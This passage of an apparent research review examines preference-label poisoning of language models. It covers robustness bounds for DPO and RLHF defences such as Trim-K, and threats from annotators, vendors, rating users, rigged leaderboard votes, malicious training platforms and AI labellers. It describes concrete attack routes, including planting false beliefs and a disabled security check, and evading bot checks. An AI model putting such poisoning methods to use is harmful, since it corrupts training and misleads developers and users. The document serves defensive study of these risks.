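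The missing constants are large. One of them, in Zhou and colleagues' bounds, is 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the largest score gap the model allows. It is about 11 if the strongest preference allowed is nine to one, and about 101 if it is 99 to one. Zhou and colleagues found that Mandal and colleagues' bound lacked this factor only because of an error in the proof. The current version of Mandal and colleagues' theorem has its own exponential factor.

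With 384 features, ξ is at most 1/384 in Zhou and colleagues' normalisation, so flipping 0.3% of the labels (α = 0.003) makes α/ξ at least 1.15. If no score gap exceeds 1, the theorem's bound on the suboptimality gap is then at least 5.9 times an unspecified constant. Under the same assumptions, even the worst policy has a suboptimality gap of at most 2, so the bound rules out no policy unless the constant is below about a third.

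A better method probably could not improve much on this in the worst case. Zhou and colleagues point to a lower bound, proved for learning from numerical rewards, that grows with α times the number of features. The worked example suggests why. If 384 questions share the pairs equally, each gets 0.26% of them. By flipping half of those, or 0.13% of the dataset, an attacker can erase all the information in the labels about one question.

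More data removes the error due to chance, but not the error due to a fixed share of flipped labels. If the attacker can flip only a fixed number of labels, the flipped share α shrinks as the dataset grows, and so does the bound.

Without added privacy noise, Zhou and colleagues' method is ordinary maximum likelihood, so their guarantee also holds for standard DPO with no defence. Like the bound for R3M, the guarantee gives a developer no reason to prefer a robust method.

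The analysis does find that RLHF and DPO differ in how much the data must cover. In the RLHF version, the developer considers all the reward models that fit the data reasonably well and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Because of this pessimism, the data only have to cover the directions that distinguish the target policy. The DPO bound requires coverage for every policy in the class, which is a much more demanding condition. Developers normally run PPO without the pessimistic step, so the stronger guarantee does not apply to it.

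### Flips before and after privacy noise

Some annotators may want to keep their true preferences private. In *randomised response*, software flips each label with a known probability q before passing it on, so that no single label reveals much. Training then uses a corrected loss equivalent to rDPO, which multiplies the effect of each label by c = 1/(1 − 2q) to offset the random flips. If q is about 27%, c is about 2.2, and if q is about 38%, c is about 4.1.

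Zhou and colleagues show that the term for the attack in their bounds is c times larger if the attacker flips labels after the noise is added rather than before. The noise dilutes earlier flips along with the honest labels, and the correction restores both to their original strength. Later flips avoid the dilution, but the correction still multiplies their effect by c.

They tested this with GPT-2 large on 1,697 comparisons, generated by GPT-4o, about financial decisions. With 10% of the labels corrupted and q at 38%, the trained model won 64.4% of comparisons against its starting point when the corruption came first and 58.6% when it came last. With q at 27%, the figures were 69.6% and 65.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The corrupted labels were chosen at random, so the test illustrates the effect of the order but not the worst case.

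### Trimming the pairs with the longest feature differences

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed two versions of DPO designed specifically for chosen flips. Both give each pair a score, the length of the gradient shift that a flip would cause in a log-linear policy:

s = β · ‖Δψ‖

Swapping the two answers in a pair reverses Δψ without changing its length, so the defender can compute the correct scores from poisoned data. The defender also needs an upper limit K on the number of flips. *Trim-K* removes the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not they were flipped, because these would do the most harm if they had been. It then trains on the rest.

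*Soft-Trim-K* keeps every pair but gives the K highest-scoring ones less weight:

weight = e^(−(K + 1 − rank)/τ)

In the main test, K is 48,000 and τ is 20,000. The highest-scoring pair then has a weight of 0.09, and the weights rise to almost 1 at rank 48,000. A smaller τ brings the method closer to Trim-K, and a larger τ closer to ordinary DPO.

The analysis compares the gradient that the defender uses with the gradient on the full clean data. The difference has two parts. The *defence bias* is the error from dropping or downweighting pairs, which would exist even if nobody had flipped anything. The *surviving attack* is the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. For Trim-K with N pairs,

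defence bias ≤ (K·δ + S) / N

surviving attack ≤ K·δ / (N − K)

where S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the highest score among the pairs kept. Adding the two gives a bound on the gradient error, which leads to bounds on the parameters and the policy:

parameter distance ≤ gradient error / μ

KL divergence ≤ ½ · (parameter distance)²

Here μ is the curvature of the loss. When the loss curves more, a constant error in the gradient moves the parameters less. These bounds hold after any number of training steps, provided that training stays within some distance R of the reference policy. Yang and colleagues show that without a lower limit on curvature, even a small constant error in the gradient can move the parameters further with every step.

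By the same reasoning, K flips can shift the average gradient of DPO with no defence by at most S/N, which is also one of the terms in the bound for Trim-K. The gradient bound that a defender can calculate from the scores is therefore never smaller with Trim-K or Soft-Trim-K than with no defence. A tighter version of the theorem uses the actual defence bias, which may be much smaller, but this bias depends on the clean labels. Yang and colleagues write that their theorem does not rank methods or predict which will do best against a particular attack.

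### How large the bound is

Yang and colleagues do not calculate their bound for a realistic dataset. The following example is not from their paper, and its assumptions favour the defence. It sets β to 1, uses 384 features (the number in their main test), and gives every feature difference the maximum length of 2. The attacker flips 0.3% of the labels.

1. Every score is 2, so the defence bias is at most 0.012 and the surviving attack at most 0.006. The gradient bound is 0.018.
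2. The squared lengths of the feature differences average 4. Spread over 384 directions, this leaves at most 4/384 for the direction with the least. The logistic loss multiplies that by at most ¼, so the curvature is at most 0.0026.
3. The bound on parameter distance is therefore at least 0.018/0.0026, or 6.9.
4. Half the square of 6.9 gives a bound on the KL divergence of at least 23.9 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

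A parameter distance of 6.9 can change the odds between two answers by a factor of e^(2 × 6.9), or about a million. The guarantee would still hold if an answer that the clean model prefers by 1,000 to one became 1,000 times less likely than its alternative. The share of flipped pairs would have to be below about 0.1% to rule out a 99-to-one preference falling to even odds. With 4,096 features, it would have to be below 0.01%, or three flips in 30,000 pairs.

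Less favourable assumptions loosen the bound. With β = 0.1, the value Pathmanathan and colleagues mostly used, the parameter bound is ten times as large. The value of μ also depends on the flattest point of the loss in the training region. In the main test, clean training moved the parameters about 20 from the reference policy, so R must be at least 20. At that distance, a pair whose feature difference has length 1 can have a curvature factor of two billionths instead of ¼. The resulting bound would be far above 40, the largest possible distance between two runs that stay within 20 of the same point.

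The theorem is correct and shows which quantities matter, but it is too loose to rule out much when used as a safety certificate for a dataset of this kind.

### Tests with 30% of the labels flipped

Yang and colleagues tested their methods on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They trained log-linear policies on fixed features from a small language model and flipped 48,000 of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They measured the average KL divergence from the clean policy over 5,000 held-out prompts. For each prompt, the policies chose among 100 answers, 98 of which came from elsewhere in the data, so the measure partly reflects how a policy treats irrelevant answers.

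One attack flipped the 48,000 pairs with the highest scores. The targeted attack used the earlier greedy search to push the model as far from the reference policy as clean training does, but in the opposite direction. Regularised versions add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
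| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Regularised Soft-Trim-K | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K's best result, a fall from 0.155 to 0.018, was against an attack that flipped the labels of exactly the pairs Trim-K removes, so no flipped label survived. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and Trim-K reached the same figure on clean labels when the defender wrongly assumed 48,000 flips.

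Against the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence. It removed 48,000 pairs, but these included only 42% of the flipped pairs and almost 28,000 honest ones. The remaining data still had 25% of its labels flipped. The penalty reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296, and adding Trim-K reduced it further to 0.1176, or by 9.3%. When the defender removed the same number of pairs at random instead, the divergence was 0.009 higher, so the scores carry some useful information about this attack.

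WDPO, a method designed for data that differ from the population of interest, outperformed both new methods against the targeted attack. Its divergence was about 0.1 with or without flipped labels. Like the regularised methods, it penalises movement away from the reference policy, which limits what a model can learn from both flipped and unflipped labels. Regularised DPO had a divergence of 0.069 even on clean data.

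rDPO, the corrected loss for random errors, was best against random flips and worst against targeted ones. With an assumed error rate of 30%, the correction multiplies the effect of every flip by 2.5, including those an attacker has chosen.

None of the attacks was designed to get around Trim-K. An attacker who knows the rule can compute the scores and flip only pairs that the defender will keep. If the attacker flips 30% of the labels and the defender trims 30% of the pairs, trimming would remove only honest pairs and raise the share of flipped labels to 43%. The theorem covers this attack, but the experiments do not show how much damage it would do.

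### Smaller attacks and wrong guesses

A second set of tests varied the number of targeted flips on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs each and three runs. This time the measure compared only the two answers in each held-out pair. Each table cell gives figures for DPO, regularised DPO and regularised Trim-K, in that order.

| Dataset | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
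|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 / 0.030 / 0.030 | 0.035 / 0.034 / 0.034 | 0.076 / 0.040 / 0.038 | 0.110 / 0.043 / 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 / 0.039 / 0.039 | 0.034 / 0.048 / 0.048 | 0.083 / 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.120 / 0.072 / 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 / 0.023 / 0.024 | 0.024 / 0.027 / 0.027 | 0.049 / 0.030 / 0.029 | 0.071 / 0.032 / 0.030 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the regularised defences left the policy at least twice as far from the clean one as the attack did with no defence. They clearly helped only at rates of 20% and above. Almost all of the benefit came from the penalty, since regularised DPO and regularised Trim-K never differed by more than 0.004. Most published attacks on language models use rates of 5% or less, but the label-only attack on safety used about 25%, which is in the range where these defences helped.

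The attacker always aimed for the same distant target, which may have made the small attacks weaker than they had to be. With 5% of the labels, the search cancelled only about a third of the gradient that opposed this target, and a nearer target might have allowed a more effective attack.

A real defender also has to guess K, the number of flipped labels. Yang and colleagues fixed a targeted attack at 20% and varied the defender's assumption from 0% to 32%. Regularised Trim-K outperformed DPO at every assumed level, including 0%, where it removes nothing and only the penalty remains. Unregularised Trim-K generally got worse as the assumed number of flips rose.

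They also chose K by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real defender does not have. For unregularised Trim-K, this led them to remove nothing in eight of nine runs. Across all methods, only 15 of 36 choices were at least as high as the true number of flips, as the guarantee requires, so the guarantee often does not cover the value of K that works best.

The last test replaced the log-linear policy with a small neural network with eight hidden units and fixed input features. With 30% of the labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 for regularised DPO and 0.115 for regularised Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 training steps lowered the divergence for regularised Trim-K to 0.106. The proofs do not cover this network, partly because its loss may have several minima.

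### How an average can hide one changed answer

An average divergence of 0.018 over 5,000 prompts can result from large differences on a few of them. If a clean model refuses a request 99% of the time and a poisoned model refuses it 1% of the time, the divergence on that prompt is 4.5 nats. Twenty such prompts would produce an average of 0.018 even if the two models agreed perfectly on the other 4,980. Published results do not include the distribution of divergence over prompts in these tests.

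The suboptimality gap has the same weakness, because it averages reward over the prompts that users normally send. A trigger attack might hardly affect it, since ordinary users never type the secret word.

The policy bound for Trim-K holds for each prompt separately, because limiting how far the parameters move also limits how much any answer can change. This is the right kind of guarantee against an attack on a single answer, but the bound is too loose to be useful. A bound on every answer is generally looser than a bound on the average, because it has to cover the question with the fewest honest labels. However, a fairly small bound on the average can still allow the attack on answers A and B.

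A *certified defence* would go further and prove, for each comparison, that fewer than a certain number of flips cannot change its outcome. For a reward model, one could do this without assuming linearity by splitting the pairs into separate parts, training a model on each, and having the models vote on which answer is better. Each flip can affect only one model, so if the leading answer wins by more than 2K votes, K flips cannot reverse the result. Protecting a result against 90 flips would take more than 180 reward models that nearly all agree, each trained on about 165 of 30,000 pairs.

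As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a certified defence of this kind for preference-trained language models. Other theoretical work has moved to different settings. For example, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers problems with several agents.

### Annotators who misreport to get their way

The guarantees so far assume an attacker who may do anything within a budget. Some false labels could instead come from annotators who want the model to share their views and exaggerate to get more influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that remove the incentive to exaggerate. A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can expect to get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

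Two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are provably not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. In one example, an annotator who disagrees strongly with everyone else claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about. This gives the annotator far more influence over the policy than an honest report would.

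However, strategyproofness can greatly reduce how well the trained policy satisfies annotators. With k annotators, any fully strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best policy would give them, no matter how much data they provide. The proof treats training as an election and applies Gibbard and Satterthwaite's classic voting theorem, which states that a strategyproof rule either follows one fixed voter or chooses between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can leave nearly everyone dissatisfied.

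Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the developer can set each feature of the policy's average behaviour independently of the others. Their method fits a separate reward model for each annotator and takes the median weight for each feature. An annotator whose weight is already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating it, because the median does not change. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, the method chooses the policy that does best in the worst case.

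The method is only approximately strategyproof, since each reward model contains some chance error. With d features and n labels per annotator, an annotator can gain at most an amount proportional to √(d/n) by misreporting. The suboptimality gap is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

where the second term also includes a factor for coverage. The two terms pull in opposite directions, because more annotators reduce the first and increase the second. With 384 features, and leaving out the constants and the coverage factor, both terms fall below 1 only with more than 384 annotators who each label about 57 million pairs.

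This theory covers annotators who pretend to have different preferences, but only if their labels still follow from some linear reward function. An attacker who flips 90 chosen labels may not fit that description. Strategyproofness also does not exclude annotators with harmful aims. An annotator who sincerely wants the model to give dangerous answers would do best to label honestly, and the method would count that preference like any other. The median would keep that annotator's influence small as long as most of the others disagree.

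## Who could flip labels in practice

In the theory, an attacker has a budget of K flips, and in most experiments the attacker can choose any pair in the dataset. In practice, the budget depends on how many labels the attacker handles and who checks them. One hired annotator may reach a fraction of a percent of the labels, while whoever controls the training software can reach all of them.

### Hired annotators

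An attacker can sign up on a crowdwork site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, get hired through an outsourcing company, or bribe existing annotators. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 question–answer pairs in the safety dataset they used, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. The 330,000 figure counts safety ratings of single answers, but the same release, described in *BeaverTails*, also has 361,903 preference labels. If all 70 people did an equal amount of work, any four of them supplied 5.7% of both the ratings and the preference labels.

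The chip company NVIDIA spread the labeling of two datasets across many more people. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people rated answers on several qualities. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, with three to five for each pair. The last two columns of the table are calculated as if each annotator did an equal share of the labeling.

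| Dataset | Annotators | Size | Labels per annotator | Share from four annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeaverTails*, larger release | 70 | 361,903 preference labels | 5,170 | 5.7% |
| *HelpSteer* | about 200 | 37,120 samples | 186 | 2% |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | over 6,400 | 40,476 pairs | 19–32 | 0.06% |

Most of the published attacks would need more than four annotators out of 70. RankPoison, the attack on answer length, would need nine, because it has to flip 3% of the pairs and its filter allows flips on only a quarter of pairs. Undoing a model's safety training with random flips required flipping half of the dataset, which would take 35 of the 70 annotators.

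A few annotators would label enough comparisons to make the 90 flips that promoted one answer in a reward model. That dataset had 30,144 comparisons, so four of 70 annotators would label about 1,720. But if the work is assigned at random, they would see only about five of the 90 pairs the attack selected. They would have to flip the best 90 of their own pairs instead, which would come from roughly the nearest 5% of the dataset rather than the nearest 0.3%. No one seems to have tested whether flipping those pairs would work against a language model.

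The checks on these annotators were fairly strict. According to *Safe RLHF* (2023), a paper from the same project, about 200 candidates took an entry test and 70 passed by matching at least 90% of the researchers' answers. A quality team reviewed each batch of labels. The researchers then rechecked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of those labels. Preference labels seem unlikely to have met that standard, because annotators agreed with one another on only 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. They agreed on 81.7% of the safety ratings, so the check may have worked better for those.

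Annotators could flip some labels and still pass even a reliable check that requires 90% agreement with the researchers' labels. Suppose honest labels match the researchers' 95% of the time. If the four annotators flip 90 of their 1,720 labels, agreement falls to just over 90%, and their batches still pass on average.

The rules in *HelpSteer3-Preference* protect against flipped labels better than a simple majority vote. Annotators score each pair from −3 to 3, without a zero, and the sign shows which answer is better. The team kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than 2. They then averaged the three, rounded the average, and excluded pairs with a result of zero from reward model training. A pair therefore gets a winner only if all three scores favour the same answer. The only scores with opposite signs that differ by no more than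 2 are −1 and 1, and the average of any mix of three such scores rounds to zero.

When three annotators label a pair, a lone attacker cannot reverse the winner unless both of the others also choose the wrong response. The attacker can still get the pair removed with a single vote that neither response is valid. Removing an honest label shifts the margin half as much as flipping it.

A few annotators could also supply all the labels for a small part of a large dataset. Indonesian accounts for 2.1% of the 8,063 multilingual pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, or about 170, and a handful of fluent speakers could label all of them. In the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so colluders would need many more votes to win a majority on those prompts.

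### Vendors and public datasets

Hiring more annotators does not protect labels from someone who can edit them after collection. Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for the general, science and code parts of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which make up 80% of the pairs. Anyone who could edit Scale AI's records before delivery could change any of those labels. They could also change every annotator's score for a pair, so the outlier filter would not detect the edits.

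Public datasets create a similar risk after the labels are collected, because developers combine them. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, for example, include pairs from HelpSteer2 and other collections. Flips in one collection would carry over into every dataset built from it, although they would make up a smaller share of the combined labels. Someone who publishes an altered copy of a dataset controls every label in it, and can change the prompts and answers too.

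A developer can compare a copy of a dataset with the original release to find later changes, but not flips made before release. Wrong labels from a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, went unnoticed for months.

### Users who rate a model's answers

In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate answers but cannot write the answers. In one experiment, the attacker tried to train a model to treat an invented animal, the "wag", as real. The attacker's prompt supplied a false statement and a true one, and told the model to flip a coin to decide which to repeat. The attacker rated the false statement positively whenever the model repeated it.

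The coin flip keeps both answers likely. If the model never gave the false answer, the attacker would have nothing to reward, and if it always did, the rating would have little effect on the model. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 47% and Zephyr 7B 68%.

The main experiments trained Zephyr 7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, with KTO rather than DPO. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false statement about wags 51% of the time, up from 5%. The rate rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts ended with the question "What is a Wag?". General knowledge scores hardly changed. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 80.7% of the time, up from 34%.

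The effect on ordinary conversation was much weaker. When asked open-ended questions about wags or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even with 40% of 5,000 examples poisoned. With half of 10,000 poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Code was an exception, as training with only 200 poisoned examples led the model to turn off a security check on web connections in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

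With DPO, the multiple-choice figure was only 11%, although *LLM Hypnosis* calls the results comparable.

The attacker here has more power than a label-only attacker, who can only use answers already in the data. This attacker puts the false answer in the prompt and gets the model to repeat it, so the method is closer to an injection attack. The attacker also has no honest labels to overturn, because nobody else asks about wags.

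A single user supplies only a tiny share of the ratings in a popular product, but the number of poisoned ratings may matter more than their share. In one experiment, a model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The experiment is close to the test that is still missing, which would put poisoned preference pairs in a growing dataset, but it used ratings of single answers instead of pairs.

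The experiments simulated user feedback rather than testing a deployed product. A developer could probably block the simplest version of the attack by ignoring ratings on answers whose text the user had supplied. Limiting the number of ratings each account contributes would also help, unless the attacker had many accounts.

### Votes on public comparison sites

Researchers have studied vote manipulation most closely on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Visitors write their own prompts, and the site hides the models' names until they vote, so an attacker must first work out which models wrote the answers.

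In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found it easy to identify which model wrote an answer. They collected many answers to the same prompt from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers identified a target model with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated attacks using 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to have written one of the answers, and so skipped most comparisons.

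Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can also change the target's rank by voting between two other models, because the Bradley–Terry fit links all the scores. *InterPol* (2026) similarly adds votes against models ranked above the target. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested a simple rule on about 100,000 votes for 55 models. The attacker votes for the target if it appears, and otherwise for the weaker model. This raised models by up to 15 places. A slower method, which recalculates the scores before each vote, raised them by up to 20.

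| Simulation | Change in rank | Comparisons used |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, votes for the target only | 5th to 1st | 206,000, with 3,127 votes |
| Huang and colleagues, votes for the target only | 129th to 125th | 24,000, with 381 votes |
| Min and colleagues, votes for the target only | up 4 places on average | 20,000 |
| Min and colleagues, votes in all comparisons | up about 10 places on average | 20,000 |
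| *InterPol*, votes for the target only | 5th to 1st | 45,800 |
| *InterPol*, also votes against higher-ranked models | 5th to 1st | 22,200 |
| Fleisig and colleagues, slower method | up 20 places at most | up to 10,000 |

The simulations used different models and votes, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so the attacks that took 10,000 votes might take about 500,000 there. Its smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the dataset Fleisig and colleagues tested.

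Defences mainly make an attack more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, mostly for building the classifiers. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or about $450,000 for 206,000 comparisons. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and rate limits, and was adding logins and more bot checks.

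Some of these checks had already failed in October 2024, when Zhao, Rush and Goyal sent 100 automated queries to the site and got past its bot checks (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024). Filtering out improbable votes did not stop the attacks either. When Min and colleagues discarded votes for models with less than a 30% chance of winning, their methods still raised the target model by six or seven places.

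An attacker may not need to cast dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd to 18th place by adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. This method skews only the choice of prompts, so every vote could be sincere, and a search for false labels would then find nothing.

A rigged leaderboard misleads people who choose between models, but it affects the models themselves only if someone trains on the votes. LMArena has released some of its votes as a public dataset, and the French government's comparison site, *compar:IA* (2026), collects votes for reuse as preference data. The site plans to gather tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each new language. It may also ask users for broad information about themselves, but only if they opt in and without detailed profiling. This protects privacy but leaves less information for tracing coordinated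 voters.

Rigged votes could affect training very differently from rankings. Thousands of votes for one model might teach a reward model to favour that model's style, but the content of the answers would vary with the prompts. Huang et al., Min et al. and Fleisig et al. measured only the effect on rankings. An attacker who wanted to poison training would vote based on what the answers said, and would have to write prompts that produced suitable answers.

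### Fine-tuning platforms

A company training a model on its own preference data may use a hosted service or an open-source library. Whoever controls that software can change any label after the company has checked its data. In the topic-based attack from *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, a classifier built into the platform picks the pairs to flip. Customers with other kinds of data get normal training, so testing the platform on an unrelated task would not reveal the attack.

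In the paper's hate-speech experiment, the researchers used the classifier to find hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion and age. They flipped the labels on different shares of the examples it found and trained reward models built on two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2.

| Share of hate-speech pairs flipped | Share of all pairs | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
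|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

A customer who checked only accuracy might miss the attack, especially with GPT-2, whose accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when half of the hate-speech labels were flipped. The poisoned reward models generally gave higher scores to a separate set of texts related to hate speech, which fits the attacker's aim, but the experiment is small.

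If the platform flips labels only during training, the customer could check for it by training a second reward model with other software and comparing the two models on the sensitive topic. Comparing the uploaded file with a saved copy would not reveal the change. Anyone can inspect the code of open-source tools, but a malicious change to a popular one could reach many developers before anyone noticed it. One such library, TRL, has been downloaded over 8 million times, according to the paper.

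### AI systems that label in place of people

When a language model supplies the labels, an attacker may be able to affect every label by changing any one of three things: the model's instructions, the code that turns its scores into preferences, or the choice of model. An attacker who can write some of the answers could also try to manipulate the model that judges them. Min and colleagues cite several studies that fooled language models acting as judges in this way, though in evaluations rather than in training.

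AI labels also contain errors that no attacker caused. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that GPT-4, which labelled the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets, scored 86% on RewardBench and tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Asking the same model to label a pair several times would not remove this bias, because its errors are not independent. A second model from another developer, or people checking a random sample, would test the labels better.

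Human annotators can also have a language model choose their labels without the developer's knowledge. The rules for *HelpSteer3-Preference* forbid annotators from using language models and require them to justify each choice in a sentence or two. These justifications make a careless flip easier to spot, but a dishonest annotator could have a language model write a plausible justification.

### Evidence of real attacks and what developers disclose

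The studies described here are simulations or tests by researchers. None of those that examine attacks in detail documents deliberate preference poisoning of a deployed model. Wu and colleagues call the practical use of poisoning attacks an open research question. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate their leaderboard, but their statement was about rankings, not training data.

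The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no one has tried. A few well-chosen flips hardly change a reward model's accuracy, and a flipped label can look like an honest difference of opinion. A developer who noticed a model behaving strangely would also struggle to tell an attack from ordinary problems with feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* cites OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy in GPT-4o as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback, and that case involved no known attacker.

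Human annotators still matter for the most advanced models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring specialists to label data, either directly or through vendors. OLMo 3's description of its preference data allows a more direct check than most of the developers' descriptions covered here, because it gives the rule that assigned many of the labels. For human labels, the largest share supplied by any one person or vendor, especially on a single topic, is more informative than the total number of annotators. It would also help to know who can edit the labels before training begins.
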